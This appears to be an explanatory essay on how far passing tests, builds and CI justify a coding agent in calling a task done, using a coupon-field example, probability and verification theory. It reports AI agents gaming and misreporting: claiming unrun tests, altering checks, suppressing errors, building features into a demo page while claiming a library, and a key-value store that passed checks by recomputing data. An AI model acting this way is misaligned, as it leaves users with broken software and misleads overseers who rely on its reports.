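# What passing automated checks should and should not license an AI agent to conclude

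## How coding agents work and check their work

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. The user describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports what it did. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

As it works, a coding agent usually runs automated checks, which are programs that return pass or fail on a piece of work, for instance by running one function on a chosen input and comparing the output with the correct answer. Agents often report the task as done once the checks pass. However, a pass is evidence only about what the check examined, and the user asked for something larger, such as a working feature or a library that other programmers can use. This gap existed long before AI, but with coding agents the same system often writes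 the code, picks the checks, reads the results and decides when to stop.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent runs. The harness, which is the software around the language model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request, and it ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool calls.

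*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, defines a coding agent as one that reads a requirement, explores and edits a workspace, runs what it wrote, and decides what to try next. Under this definition, checking its work is part of the agent's job.

The model gets information about the software only from the text, and sometimes images, that tools return. A test run gives it a few lines such as "48 passed", and it gets the contents of a web page only if a tool opens the page. In a long task, the conversation can outgrow the amount of text that the model can take in. The harness then replaces it with a shorter version, so the model may write its final report with only a condensed record of checks it ran hours earlier.

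The agent's final message is also separate from its work. Bolin gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and points out that the main output is usually the code on the user's machine. In the loop as he describes it, control returns to the user after the final message, and no step compares that message with the code.

### What the common checks look at

The quickest checks examine the code without running the program. A *build* turns source files into something that a computer can run or a browser can load. It fails if, say, a file is missing or the code breaks the grammar of its language. A *type checker* compares the kinds of value that parts of the code supply and expect, so it catches a function that needs a number but receives text. A *linter* scans the code for patterns listed in a set of rules, such as unused variables or constructions that tend to cause bugs.

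A *unit test* runs one small piece of code, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. An *integration test* runs several pieces together, for example the ordering code and the database, to check whether they exchange data correctly. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole system along the path a user would take. For a website, a tool such as Playwright opens a browser, fills in forms, clicks buttons and reads what appears. End-to-end tests are slower than unit tests and harder to keep working, and projects tend to have far fewer of them.

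Projects usually run these checks through *continuous integration*, or CI. Whenever somebody submits a change, a server runs the project's chosen checks and shows a green mark if they pass, which is why people call a passing project "green".

An agent's *provided checks* are the ones it receives with the task or finds in the project. An agent can also write its own checks.

### Specifications, oracles, mocks and hidden tests

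A *specification* is a statement of what the software should do. It can be a long formal document or one sentence from a user. *AgentSWE* divides each of its requirements into a goal, an interface (how to launch the result and which files it must include), constraints on what the agent may touch, and resources. The goal includes what counts as serving the user. Everyday requests rarely spell that out, so the agent has to fill it in. The *deliverable* is what the user asked for, in the form they will use.

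Every test also needs a *test oracle*, the testers' term for whatever determines whether the observed behaviour is right for a given input. In a simple unit test, the oracle is a number that the programmer typed in. It can also be another program. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for turning existing code into training tasks for coding agents, uses a working reference copy of the software. An agent derives inputs and boundary cases from the task statement, runs them on the reference copy and records the outcomes. Where the statement fixes the output, the recorded outcome becomes the expected value. Where the statement leaves something open, the test checks only what the statement requires, such as a certain type of error but not its wording. An agent then removes any check that the statement does not support and reruns the tests on the reference copy. After that, the tests stay fixed, and the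 grader runs each submission against them.

Even a careful oracle checks only some of a program's behaviour. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) note in *Building to the Test* that test suites sample behaviours rather than list them all, so software can pass while lacking much of the correct behaviour.

A *mock* is a stand-in for a part of the system that would be slow, expensive or risky to use in a test. For example, tests of an online shop should not charge real credit cards, so programmers replace the payment service with a few lines of code that return a fixed answer. This is ordinary good practice, but the test then relies on someone's assumptions about how the payment service behaves instead of using the service itself.

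*Hidden tests* are tests that graders run on an agent's work afterwards and that the agent does not see. Benchmarks use them for scoring, and developers also reward models for passing tests during training. An agent cannot fit its work to the details of a test it has never seen, so hidden tests are better evidence than visible ones. However, they still check only a sample of the code's possible behavior, and somebody had to choose how to decide whether a result is correct.

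### A coupon field that does nothing

Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks an agent to add a coupon field to the checkout page. A customer with $50 of goods should be able to type SAVE10, press "Apply" and see the total drop to $45. An outside payment service holds the list of valid codes and returns the new total.

The agent adds the field and the button, writes the code that sends the coupon to the payment service, and writes some tests. In those tests, a mock replaces the payment service and answers every request with "accepted, new total $45". The build succeeds, and the linter and type checker report no errors. The type checker can't check whether the payment service will accept the request, because the request leaves the shop as text over the network. The unit tests pass, and so do the integration tests, which use the mock. The project's only end-to-end test, in which a customer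 buys socks without a coupon, still passes. CI is green, and the agent reports that coupon codes now work.

In the real shop, the button does nothing. The payment service requires the name "promotion_code" for the code, but the agent's request uses "coupon". The service returns an error, which the shop's code writes to a log that customers never see, and the total stays at $50.

All of those tests did pass, but the agent had used the same guessed name in both the product and the mock, so the tests could only confirm that its code matched its guess.

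Real failures look much like this one. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and app-building tools as of November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one example, a shop was supposed to take 10% off the whole cart for orders over $40, but the agent's code took 10% off individual items that cost more than $40. In another, a button in a journal app was supposed to produce an AI summary. The request behind the button failed and the code logged the error in the browser's developer console, but the user kept seeing "Generating…". The lab found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that an application would appear to run. These examples are good evidence that the coupon story is realistic, but they don't show how common such failures are now, because the lab gives no rates and today's models are considerably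 stronger than the ones it used.

### Four failures that people confuse

"The agent said it was done and it wasn't" can describe quite different events.

Sometimes an agent reports a check that it never ran. It writes in its final message that tests passed, but the record of its tool calls contains no test command. Anyone with that record can verify that the claim is false.

In other cases the agent alters the check, so that a pass no longer depends on the work. Researchers treat this as a form of *reward hacking*, exploiting a flaw in a measure of success to score well without doing the task. Evaluators have to look for it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR flags suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several human reviewers then examine them before METR publishes a result.

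An agent can also pass a legitimate check while neglecting what it was asked to deliver. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft produced this result in a controlled experiment. They asked Copilot CLI, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The check was a set of 222 browser tests that compared the new table with the original. These tests need a page to click on, so they ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests while it worked and see which ones passed, but it could not read the test code.

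The agent used the tests in 11 of those 12 runs and finished each with 221 or 222 passes. In seven of the 11, however, at least some of the tested behaviour was implemented in the demo page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent's final message still listed "standalone table primitives" among the results. To confirm the finding, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one affected run, whereas 12 of the 29 failed in a run where the demo used the library.

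Ma and colleagues distinguish this failure from reward hacking because nothing was wrong with the check. A correct library would have passed all 222 tests, and every run's instructions called for reusable parts. The study covers only two agents and one task, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

Finally, an agent can conclude too much from tests it passed legitimately. The coupon agent did this, and so did the agents in the six remaining runs of the same experiment, which had no access to the browser tests. These six agents were told to exit once they considered the work complete and correct. They built real libraries, wrote their own unit tests and stopped, but between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours were missing or wrong. None of the six tried the table in a browser, and one decided against a browser test because "the unit tests cover the logic".

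These failures need different remedies. A record of tool calls exposes an invented test run, and locking the test files makes them hard to alter. Neither measure helps when an agent neglects a deliverable or concludes too much from a pass, because in both cases the agent honestly ran a real check and it passed. What follows is mainly about these two failures.

### Why the matter has grown

Coding agents now work on long tasks. METR measures this with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities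 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Even an agent with a long time horizon is likely to fail about half of the tasks of that length, and the user needs a way to tell which ones it failed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a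 person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Someone who runs several agents at once is unlikely to read every step each one takes, and otherwise has only the final message and the passing checks to go on. Software Engineering Daily's *Software Verification in the Age of Coding Agents* (2026) argues that tests are good at confirming the behaviour a team expects, but that the worst failures occur in cases nobody thought of, and that these blind spots grow as AI produces more code that no human has closely reviewed. A company that sells testing software sponsored the episode and has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound.

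Even METR's time horizon depends on automated checks. The tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when evaluators judge the work as a whole.

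## The steps from a passing check to a finished task

An agent that reasons from "the checks pass" to "the task is done" relies on five premises:

1. The check really ran, on the final version of the code.
2. It exercised the behaviour that the agent changed.
3. Its oracle would have rejected wrong behaviour.
4. The test conditions resemble real use.
5. What the check tests is what the user asked for.

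If any of these premises is false, every check can pass while the product is broken. In the coupon example, the mock accepted a name that the real payment service rejects, so the test conditions did not resemble real use. Small changes to the example would make each of the other premises false instead.

### Running the check on the final code

Suppose the coupon agent runs its tests, sees them pass and then makes one last edit to satisfy the linter. If that edit breaks the "Apply" button, the passing result applies only to the earlier version of the code. Or suppose the agent saves its new coupon tests in a folder that the test runner doesn't search. The runner then reports a pass based only on the shop's old tests. In both cases the agent may honestly but mistakenly report that the finished code passed its new tests.

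The software that records test results can also be faulty. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 works on using tests to judge patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. One of these works, UTBoost, repaired the program that reads test logs for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Without any new tests, the repair changed the recorded result for 64 patches in one subset of the benchmark and 79 in another. In an older experiment on repairing the PHP interpreter, which runs PHP code, the repaired interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

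This premise is usually the easiest to establish. The agent can rerun the tests after its last edit and see which ran, which the runner skipped, and how each one ended.

### Exercising the changed behaviour

In the shop's end-to-end test, a customer buys socks without a coupon, so the test passes whether or not coupons work. A *coverage* tool can reveal this, because it records which lines of a program the tests execute. But Wu and colleagues point out that a test can execute a line without checking what the line does. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites a study in which Inozemtseva and Holmes controlled for the size of the test suite and found that coverage was not strongly correlated with the suite's ability to find faults.

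Even a test that checks the right behaviour tries only some inputs. Suppose the shop's code worked out the discount itself but subtracted a flat $5 instead of 10%. A test with a $50 order would pass, because both discounts give $45. The fault would appear only with a different amount, such as an $80 order, which should cost $72 but would cost $75.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) uses a multiplication circuit to show why testing every input can be impractical. The circuit, in a computer at Dijkstra's university, multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones it would need, so users required all of them to be right. Testers who treat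 the circuit as a black box can only sample, and they may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that a convincing case for correctness has to use the program's internal structure.

His conclusion has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a tester can try every input of a function that has only finitely many, and that a passing test does show that the code works for the inputs tested.

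Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, asked when passing a set of tests would prove a program correct. Their answer concerns the rule for choosing tests, such as "include at least one order with a coupon". A rule is *reliable* if the test sets it allows either all pass or all fail. A rule is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one allowed test set reveals it. If a rule is both reliable and valid, and one test set chosen under it passes, the program is correct. If the program had an error, some allowed test set would fail because the rule is valid, and then all of them would fail because the rule is reliable. This contradicts the fact that one passed.

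The flat $5 discount shows why both properties matter. Under the rule "include at least one order with a coupon", a test set with only a $50 order passes and one with an $80 order fails, so the rule is valid for this error but not reliable. The rule "use only $50 orders" is reliable because every test set passes, but not valid because none can reveal the error.

The theorem is hard to use because someone must first show that the rule is reliable, and there is no general method for finding a rule that works for any program. Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through the code, is usually not enough.

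### Recognising a wrong result

A test can run the faulty code with an input that exposes the fault and still pass if its oracle accepts the wrong result. A test that checks only whether the checkout page shows a total passes whether the total is $50 or $45. A test that checks only for crashes also passes, because the shop's code logs the payment service's error and continues.

The expected value can also be wrong. Suppose the agent takes SAVE10 to mean $10 off. It writes code that lowers the total to $40 and a test that expects $40. Sion and April describe such code and tests as "mutually consistent and jointly wrong", because both come from the same misreading.

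The *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a human has to make this judgement when no automated oracle exists. Human judgement is slow, so researchers have looked for substitutes, but these can also be wrong.

One substitute is to compare the new program with a trusted one. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blogger's notes on a workshop about large computer systems, describes two talks on this approach. Carsten Binnig of TU Darmstadt checks AI-generated databases against DuckDB, an established database. Jiale Lao of Cornell pointed out that even the best databases, including DuckDB, sometimes return wrong results. He wants AI to prove instead that a generated database meets a mathematical specification. Another shortcut is to copy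 the expected values from the program's current output, but Wu and colleagues warn that this can lock in the fault that a patch should remove.

A difference in behavior between two programs doesn't always show which one is right. PatchDiff, another work in Wu and colleagues' review, looked for inputs on which AI-written patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. It examined 77 suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. The other 51 remained uncertain, partly because the task descriptions did not always specify the correct behavior.

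### Testing under realistic conditions

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) offer a general explanation for failures like the coupon field. A developer or agent usually revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements under a model of the environment, meaning the tests' assumptions about inputs, machines and outside services. The *model gap* is the difference between this model and the world in which the program will run. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements and what people actually want. Revising the program until it passes the same tests closes neither gap.

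Sion and April, following earlier work by Zave and Jackson, express the dependence on the environment in logic. Let *P* be the program, *S* its specification, *W* the assumptions about the environment and *R* what the user requires. A correct development needs both

*P* ⊨ *S* and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*,

where ⊨ can be read as "guarantees". In the coupon example, *S* tells the shop to send the code under the name "coupon", *W* assumes that the payment service accepts that name, and *R* is that the customer's total drops. The program does what *S* says, and if *W* were true, the customer would get the discount. The mock makes *W* true during the tests, but the real service does not.

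*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same Berkeley researchers, describes a more striking case. In Jitskit, AI agents build a key-value store from scratch for a particular machine and workload. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit produced a store that handled requests roughly six times as fast. The store also passed the correctness checks, which compared the values it returned with the values saved in it.

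A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found that the store had stopped keeping the values. The benchmark computed each value from its key and a seed (a number that starts a random-number generator). The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. This saved so much space that all the data fitted in memory. Real data, such as customers' addresses, can't be recomputed from a formula, so the store would lose it. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to test with values that contain hidden randomness, and to add checks such as restarting the store and reading the data back.

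The agents found another shortcut on a record of real requests from Meta. Most key-value stores use a hash function to spread keys across a table. The keys in this record were closely spaced whole numbers, so the agents dropped the hash function and used the keys themselves as table positions. The passing tests would mislead a user with text keys or widely spaced numbers, because the store would silently return wrong results. For a user whose keys will always be closely spaced whole numbers, the code is a legitimate optimisation, and Liu and colleagues recommend writing that condition into the specification.

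Unrealistic conditions misled engineers long before coding agents existed. In a talk that Metadata summarises, Stoica cited the missile-warning radar at Thule, which reported a massive attack on October 5, 1960. The radar had picked up its own signal reflected off the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

### Testing what the user asked for

Suppose the coupon agent corrects the field name, tests against the real payment service and sees the total drop to $45. The owner may still be unhappy to find that customers can enter SAVE10 twice. The request did not forbid this, and no test would catch it. Krentsel and colleagues list four sources of such requirement gaps. A request can omit something, it can be ambiguous, its requirements can conflict, and the user can change their mind after writing it.

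The key-value store is partly an example of omission. The Berkeley researchers had not written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and they thought few people would. The test data was also not realistic enough. Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other, so they recommend fixing both.

A blogger at Metadata who works on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software) disagrees that this requirement is easy to miss. The blogger argues that a specialist would write it down among the first, because a specification exists to state what others find too obvious to mention. This is a fair reply, since an example specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written. If that applies to every possible value, it rules out the shortcut, and the fault went unnoticed only because the test data was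 predictable.

Other omissions are harder to foresee. Liu and colleagues specified an "8 GB memory budget", and the first working store used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation starting. The specification didn't require spare memory because its human author assumed that any reasonable design would leave some. After the researchers added a field for it, the agent left about 15% free.

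Sometimes the people who write the requirements learn what they need only by seeing the result. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes building a grading system that included a report for students to use in grade-review meetings. The acceptance criteria required a checkbox for each grading criterion, and the finished report matched them exactly and passed its tests. But the students needed feedback they could read, which more tests of the checkboxes would not have revealed. It took two revisions to get from scores to written explanations.

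For the same reason, a second agent that reviews the work against the same written request may miss the same omission. The missing information has to come from the user or from evidence about how people use the product.

### What each check supports by itself

The table assumes that the check ran on the final code and that the agent read the result correctly.

| Check | What a pass licenses | What it leaves open |
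|---|---|---|
| Linter | The code contains none of the patterns that the chosen rules forbid. | Whether the program runs, and whether it does anything useful |
| Build | The tools can turn the source files into something a computer can run or a browser can load. | Whether the program starts, and what it does then |
| Type checker | The parts it can see exchange compatible kinds of value. | Whether the values are right ($50 and $45 are both numbers), and what outside services accept |
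| Unit test | For the inputs tried, this piece of code gives the results that the test expects. | Other inputs, whether the expected results are right, and whether the product uses this code at all |
| Integration test | In the cases tried, these parts work together as the test expects. | Other cases, and the real behaviour of anything that a mock replaces |
| End-to-end test | In the test environment, a user who follows this path gets the expected result. | Other paths and data, differences between the test environment and real use, and wishes that nobody wrote into the test |

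An agent can conclude from a green CI run only what the individual checks justify. An end-to-end test doesn't make the other checks unnecessary. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, for example, the browser tests covered a user clicking on the table but not a programmer importing the library.

### The limiting case: a machine-checked proof

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. For software, a sound proof shows that the program meets its stated requirements for every input and circumstance that the environment model allows. The result doesn't depend on a sample of test inputs, and nobody has to supply an expected output for each test. Krentsel and colleagues cite seL4 and IronFleet as projects that have produced such guarantees for real systems.

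The proof still depends on its model of the environment. For example, a proof that a program keeps its data after a crash may assume that the disk saves data as soon as the program writes it. If the disk works differently, the program can lose data even though the proof is correct. The proof also can't show that the stated requirements are the ones the user wanted.

The first of these limits doesn't apply in mathematics, because a theorem is about the formal system itself and there is no outside environment to misdescribe. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is proved as stated, and the only remaining question is whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended.

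*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, and its Lean version. At one point, the Lean version required a stronger assumption than the written argument, so it established a weaker result. Elsewhere the two used different reasoning, which matters less because a checked proof of the intended statement establishes it whatever reasoning it uses. The researchers who made the comparison concluded only that the Lean code had not verified the written proof as written, not that the proof was wrong.

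Researchers can look for mistranslations by independently producing several formal versions of a conjecture and testing whether they are logically equivalent. A mathematician can also read the formal statement without following the proof. For a web shop, a complete formal statement would have to describe browsers, payments and everything the owner wants, so checking it would be a large task.

### Can a thorough test suite be the specification?

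Some programmers would reject the distinction between what the tests require and what the user asked for. They would say that a thorough test suite is the specification, because it is more exact than ordinary language and a computer can run it. On this view, no requirements remain once every test passes.

For some tasks, a test suite can check every possible input. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A suite can include all of them and define the correct outputs completely, but it would not cover the circuit's speed or power consumption. Passing the suite can also be the whole task if a user asks an agent only to make certain tests pass.

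In most projects, however, the suite contains a limited number of examples. A program that only looks up each test input's expected output in a table can pass such a suite. Sion and April cite experiments in which coding agents wrote programs that memorised test inputs. These programs would be correct if the suite were the specification, but no user would accept them. People read tests as examples of a general rule and want software that follows it.

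Test suites can also require behaviour that nobody asked for. The SWE-ABS project generated stronger tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to Wu and colleagues, its researchers found that the new tests for 53 tasks were tied to particular behaviour of the developers' own solutions, and revised or removed those tests. They could recognise the tests as mistakes only because they had a standard outside the suite.

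An agent that only has to make working code faster can rely less on the test suite to define what to build, because it can treat the old program's behaviour as the requirement, including many decisions that nobody wrote down. Krentsel and colleagues note that this narrows the requirement gap, but the agent still has to compare the two programs on particular inputs. If no test stores a 4 MB value, the new version may handle such values differently without anyone noticing.

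An agent has the most reason to treat a test suite as the specification when the user has read the suite and agreed that passing it is enough. It has the least reason to do so when it wrote the tests itself, because they are based on its interpretation of the request.

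## How much a pass should raise an agent's confidence

An agent can rarely confirm all five premises, so a pass seldom proves that the work is right (that the user has what they asked for). A pass is still evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often right work passes than wrong work does. Most programs can pass a linter whether or not they work, so a clean linter run should barely raise the agent's confidence. Passing a test that wrong work almost always fails should raise it a lot.

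### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that the work is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A 70% chance of being right means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.3. After a pass,

odds after = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong),

where P(pass | right) is the probability that right work passes and P(pass | wrong) is the probability that wrong work does. The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the pass carries no information.

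Suppose an agent gets 70% of tasks like the coupon field right. The project's tests pass 95% of right work, because a slow server occasionally makes a good version fail, and 50% of wrong work. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so a pass raises the odds that the work is right from 2.3 to 4.4, and the probability from 70% to about 82%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such tasks, the agent gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The tests pass 665 of the right ones and 150 of the wrong ones, so 665 of the 815 passes, or 82%, are right.

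Suppose the agent also opens the shop in a browser, with the real payment service connected, types SAVE10 and watches the total. If this end-to-end check passes 95% of correct work but only 10% of incorrect work, about 632 correct results and 15 incorrect ones would pass, so the agent can be about 98% confident after a pass. Three or four more checks as weak as the project's tests would be needed to raise its confidence as much.

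An agent's confidence after a pass also depends on the starting probability. If the agent starts from the 35% that OpenAI estimated for research tasks of four to eight hours, passing the same tests would raise its confidence only to 51%, and passing the end-to-end check would raise it to 91%.

These figures assume, for simplicity, that the agent knows the probabilities, that they apply to the task at hand, and that work is either right or wrong. They also assume that the two checks err independently, so that the end-to-end check still catches 90% of the wrong work that passed the tests. If that check used the same mock as the tests, it would probably accept most of those 150 wrong results, and the agent's confidence should stay close to 82%. Tests that an agent writes for itself often have this weakness.

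### Retrying until the check passes

The calculation so far is for an agent that runs the tests once, on finished work. Agents usually run them, see a failure, edit the code and run them again. Suppose an agent has misunderstood the task and gets up to four attempts, each with an independent 50% chance of passing. All four fail only 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>), so about 94% of these runs end in a pass. Correct work with the same four attempts passes almost every time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.07, and a pass leaves the agent's confidence at about 71%, almost where it started.

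This example is pessimistic because it assumes that a failure never helps the agent find its mistake. Suppose instead that when wrong work fails, the agent's next version is correct half the time. Then about 800 of the 1,000 tasks end with correct work, up from 700, and about 80% of the passes are for correct work. Retrying has improved the software, but a pass when retries are allowed still justifies slightly less confidence than a pass on the first attempt.

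An agent should consider how it reached the pass. If it found the cause of a failure and fixed it, understanding the cause gives it further evidence that the work is right. If it tried one variation after another until the tests passed, the pass is weak evidence. Reporting only the final test run hides this difference.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar standard without using a starting probability. Under her *severity requirement*, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. The project's tests in the example are not severe, since half of the wrong work passes them. The end-to-end check is much more severe. The project's tests become very weak when the agent gets four attempts, because a misguided agent would fail all four only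 6% of the time.

Mayo rejects the Bayesian practice of assigning probabilities to hypotheses and instead judges a test by its severity, meaning how well it could have exposed an error. This suits a coding agent that doesn't know how often it succeeds at a new kind of task. But to tell a user how likely the software is to work, the agent also needs some estimate of its usual success rate. Both approaches require the agent to know how often incorrect work would pass.

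How much a pass should raise an agent's confidence depends on the kind of mistake. The coupon agent's tests could easily have caught a total that failed to update on the page, but they could not have caught the wrong field name, because the mock accepted it. An agent can therefore list the likely mistakes in its work and ask, for each one, whether any check it ran would have failed.

### Estimating how often wrong work passes

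*Mutation testing* can estimate P(pass | wrong). A tool makes many copies of a working program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing a 10% discount to 11%, replacing "over $40" with "$40 or more", or deleting the line that updates the total. It then runs the tests on every faulty copy, or mutant. If the tests catch 80 of 100 mutants, the estimate of P(pass | wrong) is 20%. With P(pass | right) still at 95%, a pass would raise the agent's confidence in the example from 70% to about 92%.

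This estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted faults resemble real ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, who set out the method in 1978, assumed that competent programmers write code that is nearly right, and that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults also catch most larger ones. An agent that misreads a request violates the first assumption, because its code can be far from what the user wanted even if it contains no coding mistakes. Some planted faults also leave the program's behavior unchanged, so no test can catch them, and counting them makes a test suite look weaker than it is.

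Mutation testing also treats the existing code as correct. Suppose the coupon agent's mock had accepted only the name "coupon". The tests would have caught any mutant that sent a different name, including the correct "promotion_code". The mutation score could have been perfect even though the button did nothing. A high score shows that the tests would detect changes to the code, and a low score is a clear warning that they would miss many faults.

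Real submissions give a more direct estimate. An evaluator can take a sample of agents' work, have a careful judge decide which pieces are correct, and count how many of the incorrect ones passed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks written by experienced engineers, describes a plan for this sort of audit. An independent judge will examine a sample of runs, and the team will publish how often the judge and the automated graders disagree.

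### What a long run of passes shows

A tester can also use passed tests to bound how often finished software fails in use. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 clean tests.

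The bound holds only if the tester draws the tests at random from real use and can recognise a wrong result. If the shop's owner replays 300 of last year's orders and all of them succeed, but none of those customers had a coupon, the result is no evidence that coupons work. Programmers usually choose test cases by hand, which is often a better way to find bugs but doesn't provide this bound. For the 222 browser tests in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives 1.4%, but that figure doesn't apply to programmers who import the library.

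The program must also stay the same while the tester collects the results. If an agent edits the code whenever a random test fails and then reruns the same tests, the final clean run no longer supports the bound, and the agent needs to draw a fresh set of tests.

### What maintainers thought of work that passed

The probabilities in the coupon example are invented, but several studies have measured how often passing work is wrong or unacceptable. For one published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (changes submitted for review) covering 95 issues. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. If a change had passed the benchmark's hidden tests, the maintainers decided whether to merge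 it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

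The maintainers had three main kinds of objection: the change didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. The mix differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without properly fixing the issue. Many changes that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed with Claude Opus 4, and maintainers objected only to their quality. GPT-5 had noticeably more quality problems than the Anthropic models.

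These numbers probably overstate the problem for agents in use today. METR tested models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and gave each a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual CI and may have recognised some of the human-written changes.

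### How often better tests find a fault

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a narrower study, used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. When the patch and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

In one task, a function that fits curves to data had to handle missing values in its two inputs, *x* and *y*. The benchmark's test used only data where both had missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately, then stopped with an error if the two were no longer the same length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only *x* had missing values.

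Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified, even though software developers had screened that collection by hand. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection, 23 tasks had insufficient tests, and 170 of the 599 passing patches for them (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks with insufficient tests, so the rate over the whole benchmark is much lower.

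They are also shares of *passing* work that is wrong, while the likelihood ratio depends on the share of *wrong* work that passes. One agent's results allow a rough conversion. Amazon Q Developer led SWE-bench Verified in December 2024 with 275 passes on 500 tasks, and corrections by Yu and colleagues removed seven of those passes. If all 225 failures were wrong, then 7 of 232 wrong patches had passed, or 3%. A pass would then be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 33.

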